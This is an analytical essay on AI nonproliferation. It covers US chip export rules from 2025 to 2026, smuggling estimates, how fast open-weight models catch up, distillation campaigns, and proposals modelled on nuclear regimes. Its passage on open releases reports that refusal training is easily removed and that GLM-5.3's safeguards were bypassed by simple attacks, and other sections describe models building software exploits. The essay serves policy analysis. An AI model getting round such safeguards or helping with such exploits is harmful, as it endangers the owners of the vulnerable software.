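In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced worldwide rules for exporting advanced chips in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Companies could send the chips to a group of close allies without asking permission. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) puts that group at 18 countries. BIS would almost always refuse licences for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. For all other countries, it would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that.

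Large cloud companies could apply for a single approval to build data centres around the world. In return they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.

The quotas were aimed at countries like Malaysia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years. That was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

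The framework also contained what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) calls the first export controls on model weights. They covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 computational operations. Companies from the United States and allied countries could still move such weights abroad without a licence, except to embargoed countries.

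BIS exempted open-weight models from the control. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed 10^26 operations. This was sensible, since a licence for a closed model does little good when anyone can download something better. But each strong open release would have freed more closed models from the control, so the companies that published weights would in effect have set its limit.

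On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the framework. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the framework had put in a second tier. France had feared a similar reaction to the nuclear suppliers' group. The older controls on China stayed in force. The same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to American ones, might break American export rules.

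### Selling China the second-best chip

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the design of AI chips, developed the H20 chip to sell in China under the earlier restrictions. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for it. Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Within months, the US government cleared the H20 for sale to China again.

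In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much more capable chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. BIS would consider each application for the H200 and similar chips on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay orders from American customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number American customers had received for use in the United States.

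Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the reasoning behind the change. Chinese companies had worked harder on their own chips since the bans began, and officials seem to have concluded that selling them the H200 could slow that work while American companies kept the newest designs. Cheap American reactor fuel had similarly weakened Sweden's plan to build a bomb, but Sweden had to keep that fuel out of any weapons work. BIS asked Chinese buyers to screen their customers, but the same chip can run a shopping site or train a leading model.

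Beijing was also less willing to buy than Sweden had been. By May 2026, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies held back after guidance from their government, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly worried that the American ones had hidden vulnerabilities.

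In November about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia had still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

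### Rented chips

A Chinese company could use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover this kind of service, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for new powers over remote access.

BIS issued a rule without waiting for them, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, an earlier chip that analysts use as a standard unit. If a data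 centre's operator will not identify its customers, the supplier must assume that the sale needs a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The control still applies after the chips are sold. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs American permission even for chips it already has. Canada had no comparable control over the CIRUS reactor when India changed what it used the plutonium for. But Canada knew where the reactor was, whereas BIS has to rely largely on what suppliers learn about their customers' customers.

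BIS also began to require licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. It made an exception for American companies that report their shipments. It said it would judge applications from data centres with Chinese customers case by case, but did not say what would count in their favour. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures.

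The November rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Framework. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed the control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

### How chips compare with uranium

The supply chain is the strongest part of the case for controlling chips. Even *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) accepts that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and that TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In this respect chips may be easier to control than enrichment, given Kemp's findings about simple centrifuges. Since 2022 China has had strong reasons to make its own leading chips, and it has much more money and engineering talent than Pakistan or Libya had, but it still buys and smuggles American ones.

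The large number of AI chips weakens the comparison. The research group Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100. Its *Changelog* (2026) puts 1 million of these at about 5 per cent of the cumulative total, which implies a world stock of around 20 million. The IAEA, by contrast, is concerned about 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Most AI chips are used for ordinary work. Nuclear suppliers could meet civilian demand separately with reactor fuel, but chip exporters cannot, because the same chip can recommend videos or train a model that finds security flaws. In November 2026, BIS tried to separate these uses by exempting data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommendation systems. Enforcing the exemption requires checking what the chips are used for.

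Chips are also hard to find, since they give off heat but none of the traces that nuclear inspectors look for. Large clusters use a lot of electricity, though, and Malaysia has said that data centres there will have to disclose their power use and chip imports. Hatz notes that Baker, in a 2023 study of arms control, thinks the problem could become as manageable as nuclear verification if governments develop the methods in advance. So far, smugglers have been able to get around checks on individual machines. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites an investigation that found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and putting them on other machines before an inspection.

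### How many chips got through

Nobody has an exact count of smuggled chips. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who gave figures, those selling servers reported an average of about 1,200 processors each, and those selling separate cards about 400. That implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers may exaggerate their stock or list the same goods twice. Its estimate for all of 2024, reported by Quartz, ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

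Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative reporting to identify nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it gave a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of all AI computing power in China, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia has disputed reports of this kind, saying it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*.

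Trade statistics offer a separate check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This method resembles the IAEA's search for material unaccounted for, but it is much cruder because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, one country may count goods by where they were made and the other by where they were sent.

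These estimates suggest that export controls are not keeping chips from China the way inspectors keep plutonium from non-nuclear states, but they are less worrying for the United States' ability to compete with China. If China's total was about 2 million H100-equivalents, it had roughly a tenth of the world's stock, and smuggled chips accounted for perhaps 3 per cent of the world's stock.

Epoch AI estimates that the 300,000 chips in the documented cases equal about a quarter of what China got from legal imports and domestic production combined. That combined total would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through 2025, so China's factories must have supplied less than that, or under 6 per cent of the world total.

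China's chipmakers may close some of this gap. AI Frontiers says the industry's current concentration is temporary because Chinese companies have every incentive to copy what they cannot buy. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says they are held back by controls on chipmaking equipment and by buggy, poorly documented software. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that Washington should keep the controls.

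If Epoch AI and McGuire are right, controls on chipmaking machines have mattered more than controls on finished chips, because a crate of processors is easier to hide than a chip factory. Libya similarly obtained crates of centrifuge parts but had no working enrichment plant.

### The falling threshold

Toner's point that a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach can be put into numbers. If an ability takes *C* operations today and researchers make training more efficient by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes

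*C* / *r*^*t*

The Diffusion Framework would have started to control weights at 10^26 operations. This example uses that threshold, first with *r* equal to three and then with *r* equal to six. The number of chips needed depends on the size of the training run. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, or about 8.6 × 10^21 in 100 days.

| When and how fast | Operations needed | H100s for a 100-day run at top speed |
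|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 11,600 |
| In three years, threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 430 |
| In three years, sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10^23 | 54 |

Real training runs reach only part of a chip's top speed, so a buyer would need perhaps two or three times as many chips. The change from one row to the next is still very large. A buyer who needs 11,600 H100s has to build or rent a big data centre, while one average seller of smuggled servers in CNAS's sample could supply a buyer who needs 430, even if the chips ran at little more than a third of their top speed.

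The November 2026 limit on rented computing power has the same weakness. 750 H100s would need more than four years to train a model that takes 10^26 operations with today's methods. If training efficiency tripled each year, the same number of chips could train that model in 100 days about two and a half years from now. The wait would be about a year and a half if efficiency improved sixfold each year, and almost seven years if it improved by 50%. BIS can lower the limit, but it would then have to monitor many more data centres, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

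In 1963, McNamara warned that the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five. The problem is more severe for AI, because if efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of five in about 18 months.

The table leaves out two factors that work in opposite directions. Newer chips do more than an H100, so a buyer would need fewer of them. But running a trained model also takes chips, and serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once takes far more than answering one novice's question. Chip controls can therefore limit what a government or large company does with a model for longer than they can limit who has it.

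### What a lead is worth

Better algorithms lower the threshold for everyone, including the companies with the most chips. By the time a follower can train today's best model, the leaders will have trained a better one. AI Frontiers concludes that export controls provide "a window of time" before competitors catch up, but do not stop the technology from spreading.

The size of the window depends on how fast everyone is improving. Suppose the leaders have *k* times as many chips as a follower, both sides increase their stock by a factor *g* each year, and both use equally good algorithms. The follower then reaches the leaders' present level after

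*L* = log *k* / log(*gr*)

years. If *k* is 10, roughly the world's stock compared with China's, and both sides double their chips each year, the lag is about 15 months when *r* is three and 11 months when *r* is six. A follower with a tenth of the chips is therefore only about a year behind. Cutting its share to a hundredth would double the lag, which would take much stricter enforcement than the United States has managed so far. This leaves out the possibility that the follower copies the leader's work, which would shorten the lag.

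American officials have sought both to preserve a lead in AI and to deny dangerous capabilities to others, sometimes in the same document. When BIS announced the Diffusion Framework, it wanted to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries, and to keep advanced models away from people who might use them to make biological weapons. Chip controls are much better suited to preserving a lead. The H200 rule of January 2026 contains little aimed at denial. Its conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", and it caps sales to China at half the American volume, so the cap rises whenever American customers buy more.

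Whether a lead in AI gives enough protection depends on the danger. Relative strength matters in a contest between states, so a year's advantage in finding and fixing software flaws could be very valuable. AI Frontiers similarly says that the military value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position. But some misuse does not require catching up with the leaders. A model good enough to help a novice make a pathogen stays good enough after the leaders have moved on, and the chips that trained it can still train another like it. Nvidia's H200, for example, was two generations behind the company's best chip by late 2026 but could still do everything it did when it was new.

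Delaying South Korea's nuclear programme worked because a new ruler later scrapped it. It is hard to think of a similar event that would make companies and governments stop wanting capable AI. The delay from chip controls is useful mainly if people use it to build protections, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing vulnerable software, before capable AI becomes cheap.

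## Copying a finished AI model

Chip controls make it harder to train a leading model, but someone who obtains a finished one does not have to train it. The developer may publish the weights, or an insider or a thief may take them. A rival can also distil the model by training its own model on the original's answers.

### Published weights

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 under a licence that let anyone use, change and resell them. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI had introduced a reasoning model, o1-preview, four months earlier but kept its weights private. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model.

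R1 caused alarm, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with it. They think the open models of summer 2026 are different, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its revenue. Both models come from Chinese companies, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and Moonshot AI.

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model by December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American one was Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December, so companies outside China are also giving away strong models.

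### Leaks and theft

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters (weights), to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the models' files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recover the copies people had already downloaded. That July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

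In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a compressed copy of an unreleased Mistral model. The employee had permission to use the file, and whoever leaked LLaMA probably did too. Giving a model's weights to more customers or researchers increases the number of people who could leak them.

Much less is publicly known about theft by hackers or spies. In 2023 an intruder read discussions in an internal forum at OpenAI but reportedly did not reach the systems that hold its models. A laboratory may not notice a theft, because the original file stays where it was. If it does notice, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The lack of well-documented cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model.

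### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a company writes many questions in the area it cares about, buys the stronger model's replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to write practice tasks or to grade the attempts of the model it is training. The result only approximates the stronger model, and the company needs a decent model to start from.

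Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of this by a company whose models were targeted. Anthropic said three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

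The 16 million replies would have cost little compared with developing a leading model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If each reply had 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) and the price was $25 per million tokens, the total would have been $800,000. The company also has to pay for training on the replies, so Anthropic is right to argue that large-scale distillation depends on advanced chips and that export controls therefore limit it too, but copying a model takes far fewer chips than developing it.

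These are accusations by a competitor, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation. The word "theft" is also debatable. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when companies use it on their own models, and it objects to the fake accounts and broken terms of service. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. AI companies have themselves trained models on other people's writing without asking permission.

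The quality of the copies is also in dispute. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills.

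Results from that summer support both views. In July, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading closed models at building software exploits, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. A company distilling a model can copy only the answers the model gives, and closed developers try to block requests for attack code. But Z.ai, which was not among the three companies Anthropic accused, did much better on the same test a few weeks later. Either Anthropic missed Z.ai's distillation or a follower can catch up at building exploits largely through its own work.

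### The cost of the next copy

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, a common speed for a home connection, the file takes

8 × 10^12 / 10^8 = 80,000 seconds

to send, or about 22 hours. Forkast (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take about two and a half days. A hard drive big enough for either costs perhaps $100.

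The size of a model's weights gives a laboratory some protection against theft. If the laboratory limited traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights to one megabit a second, a thief would need about three months to extract a terabyte over the network. The limit would not stop an insider who could plug in a drive.

Swedish estimates from 1955 put the cost of building the plants needed for a bomb at 250 million kronor (about $48 million then). Each further bomb would have cost about 10 million kronor, or 4 per cent as much. By contrast, each further copy of a leading AI model costs less than a millionth as much as the first.

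| | First copy | Next copy | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (Swedish estimates, 1955) | 250 million kronor for plants; eight to ten years | About 10 million kronor and 6 kg of plutonium | Needs an aircraft or missile; works once |
| Leading AI model (2026) | Hundreds of millions of dollars; weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips | A download lasting about a day | About 13 H100 chips per running copy of a trillion-parameter model; works repeatedly |

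The figure of 13 chips comes from dividing one terabyte by the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. The actual number is somewhat higher, because a chip also needs memory for the conversation it is processing. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 13 of them cost $26 an hour. One running copy can serve several people at a time. Most users would pay a hosting company for each request instead of renting the chips themselves.

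*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of having different models attempt a simulated attack on a company network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. AISI based the open models' costs on their developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more.

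These costs keep falling because developers learn to fit the same ability into a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models' performance within a year.

Pakistan spent years turning Khan's centrifuge drawings into a working plant, and Libya never managed it. A model's weights, by contrast, are a finished product, so someone who downloads them does not need to understand why the model works. The software for running it is free. Only engineers who want to improve the model have to learn how to develop one.

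### How long the lead lasts

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open one and counting the time between their releases. The results depend on the test and the end date they use.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in October 2025. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. On cyber tasks, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI (2026), AISI's US government counterpart, compared GLM-5.2, published on 16 June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 on overall ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 from February on cyber. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind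 on cyber*, measured the newer GLM-5.3 in October.

| Measured by | Model or group | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
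| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

The last row shows that the lag depends on when one measures it. After an open model comes out, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Suppose an open model is 64 days behind at release and the next one comes 100 days later, roughly the time between Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The lag then averages 64 + 100/2 = 114 days, or just under four months. That is close to Epoch AI's average, so the two measurements are probably more consistent than they seem. People preparing for a dangerous capability to spread should plan around the shorter lag at release, since anyone can use the model from that day.

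The choice of test can matter even more. On the index Raschka used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier in July 2024. On WeirdML, it only matched GPT-4, which was 16 months old by then. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so public scores probably make open models look closer to the leaders than they are in daily use.

Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and Britain followed three years later. France came more than seven years after Britain, China nearly five after France, and India almost ten after China. Pakistan's first test was 24 years after India's, and North Korea's was eight after Pakistan's. The median gap was a little over seven years, about 20 times the lag in AI. Each of those tests also added only one nuclear state, whereas an open release gives the capability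 to everyone who has the hardware or can pay to rent it.

Differences in chips alone do not explain why the lag in AI is so short. If the amount of chips doubles and training efficiency triples each year, the formula used earlier for a follower's lag gives

*k* = 6^(1/3) ≈ 1.8

for a lag of four months, where *k* is the number of chips the leader has for each one of the follower's. The real difference in training compute was much larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 operations and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI to GPT-5's 150. With an elevenfold difference in compute, the formula gives a lag of 16 months.

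The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the true ratio could be well below or well above eleven. The formula also assumes that both developers use equally good methods, and Moonshot may have trained more efficiently. But something other than chips probably shortened the lag by most of a year. Distillation is an obvious candidate, as is published research that followers can read for free. The compute for Kimi K2.5 equals about 670 H100s running for 100 days at top speed, or perhaps 2,000 at a realistic speed. A few of the sellers of smuggled servers in CNAS's sample could supply that many.

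### A release cannot be undone

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers, add safeguards or switch the model off. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently gives up these controls, because users can share copies and run them where nobody can monitor them. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily.

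Recalling a model would require every holder to delete the file, because a single surviving copy could be copied again. If 1,000 people have a copy and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. South Africa could show inspectors the material from the six bombs it dismantled, but the publisher of a model has nothing comparable to show because it does not know how many copies exist.

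This permanence also makes open models attractive. AISI lists private hosting, low cost and freedom to adapt the model among the benefits, and notes that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A hospital that builds a tool on an open model need not worry that the supplier will discontinue the model. Safety researchers also need the weights for some of their work.

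A developer can always publish a model's weights later but can never take them back, so it loses little by waiting. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks to finish safety tests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The tests did not lead to strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that researchers at Anthropic later got around the safeguards with simple attacks between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

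### What limits a copy

Anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. The United States now lets a Chinese company rent up to 750 H100s abroad without a licence, enough to run 57 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 13 H100s each. That is too few to replace the workforce of a large company or serve a country's internet users, but more than enough for a criminal gang that wants one copy to look for flaws in other people's software.

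A copy also goes out of date, because it stays the same while the leaders go on training. This matters a great deal to companies that sell AI, since customers can move to a better model. To keep up, a company has to train or copy again, and both have become harder for Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Zhipu had allegedly postponed releases because it could rent fewer advanced chips, and that closed developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. The article estimates that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind when it came out in November, but the tighter rental rule took effect two weeks after its release, so it is too early to judge whether the lag will grow.

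Leading developers can also keep a capability to themselves for a time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits on its own from start to finish. It did not put the model on general sale, but gave trusted defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

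OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 with the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. It reserved the full functions for a small group and sold the public a version that refuses advanced requests. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that by late November, subscribers paying $20 a month could use its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A rival can distil anything that ordinary customers can buy. Holding a function back protects it from distillation as well as misuse, but the company gives up the revenue from selling it.

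The head start that Anthropic gave defenders lasted about four months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's own test of exploit building, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to tell the two apart. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open models, but American government testers also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

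Open models had improved very quickly at exploiting software flaws. The test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave GLM-5.2, published in June, a score of 24 per cent and Kimi K3, from July, 32 per cent. GLM-5.3, from August, scored 54 per cent by Z.ai's own account. Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target in any of the 41 cases, while the leading closed models did so in 20 on average. The assessment appeared four days before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights.

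Closed models had also improved. Z.ai reported that Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent on ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits but not with the best model of the day. Defenders with access to the newest closed models can therefore still find flaws that an attacker with an open model would miss. This helps only if they repair those flaws before attackers exploit them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that, for about $1,000, GLM-5.3 could turn a security fix that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into a working attack.

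## Proposals for AI nonproliferation and their critics

Nobody can take back a published model, so most proposals for AI nonproliferation aim to keep dangerous models from getting out. They borrow different parts of the nuclear regime. Some would set up inspections, some would offer peaceful technology in exchange for restraint, and others would create a new treaty or guard chips as governments guard uranium.

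### Inspectors for the largest projects

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for such systems. In the passage quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, the agency would cover any project above a certain level of ability or computing power. It could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, restrict how widely a company deployed them and require audits.

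This agency would be stronger than the IAEA in one respect, since the IAEA cannot stop an NPT member from enriching uranium under safeguards. But its proponents did not expect it to prevent superintelligence. According to The Decoder, they considered superintelligence inevitable because of its benefits, its falling cost and the number of people working on it. They thought stopping it would take a "global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

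Falling costs are a problem for the agency too, because it would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspect more projects each time.

Carl Robichaud argues in Asterisk that the IAEA can do its job because people agree on what a safe reactor looks like, what an accident looks like and which activities lead towards a bomb. There is no such agreement on which AI activities are unsafe. Inspectors could not solve this by separating military from civilian work, because safety researchers worry just as much about a powerful civilian system that nobody can control.

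Hatz finds that most scholars who discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits. They point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, and the lack of any event that has united governments as Hiroshima did. Many prefer combining functions from several bodies, including the aviation and climate organisations.

### Chips in return for good conduct

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) draws on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace to propose an arrangement whose members would regulate their own leading AI developers, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement. The United States and its allies could offer this because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to leading hardware and software.

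O'Keefe does not think states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. He proposes that members instead agree on standards and write them into national law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and powerful states such as the United States would use intelligence and diplomacy against those that fell short. To control exports, he suggests a successor to COCOM, the committee that coordinated Western controls on trade with the Soviet bloc.

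He sees a danger in sharing the benefits. A state could accept chips and model weights and then leave the agreement with both, much as India kept the CIRUS reactor after Canada ended cooperation. The risk depends on which of the kinds of help he lists is given. A member can cut off subsidised access to a model that runs on its own servers, so providing that access is rather like selling reactor fuel without the enrichment plant. The comparison is imperfect because a customer can distil a model through ordinary access but can't learn to enrich uranium by buying fuel.

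O'Keefe also concedes that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Governments might be lenient with their national champions or build leading systems themselves. China's effort to make its own chips is perhaps the greatest threat to the plan, since a country that doesn't need the club's chips would lose little if expelled.

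The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* applies the NPT's rule on nuclear exports to chips. Members of its proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an International AI Agency had found to be complying with its safeguards. American export controls have mostly depended on a country's relations with Washington. Under the agreement, a country could instead gain access by accepting inspection, which might make the rule easier to defend abroad.

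*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) proposes another variant, "NPT+". They argue that rules made below the level of the state are insufficient when an individual gains more from a harmful act than they lose through social disapproval. In one of their examples, a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to look for toxic molecules. Within hours it had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules that the software predicted to be far more toxic. As Hatz describes it, NPT+ would let a limited number of states hold advanced AI, subject to norms on its use and a duty to share the benefits.

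Like the NPT, clubs of this kind divide states into those that may have the technology and those that may not, which is the treaty's least popular feature. Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive a more radical idea from 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the American Baruch Plan based on it proposed giving an international organisation control of fissile raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

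Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. They add that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If they are right, China is unlikely to join an agreement meant to preserve an American lead. It is more likely to join one that addresses a danger to both countries.

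### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the fullest case for treating AI as a proliferation problem. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They worry that AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists would make it easier for a small group to cause a catastrophe.

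They treat rivalry between great powers as a separate problem, for which they propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which states hold back from a bid for dominance because rivals could sabotage their AI projects. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous systems from terrorists and rogue states, and it has three parts.

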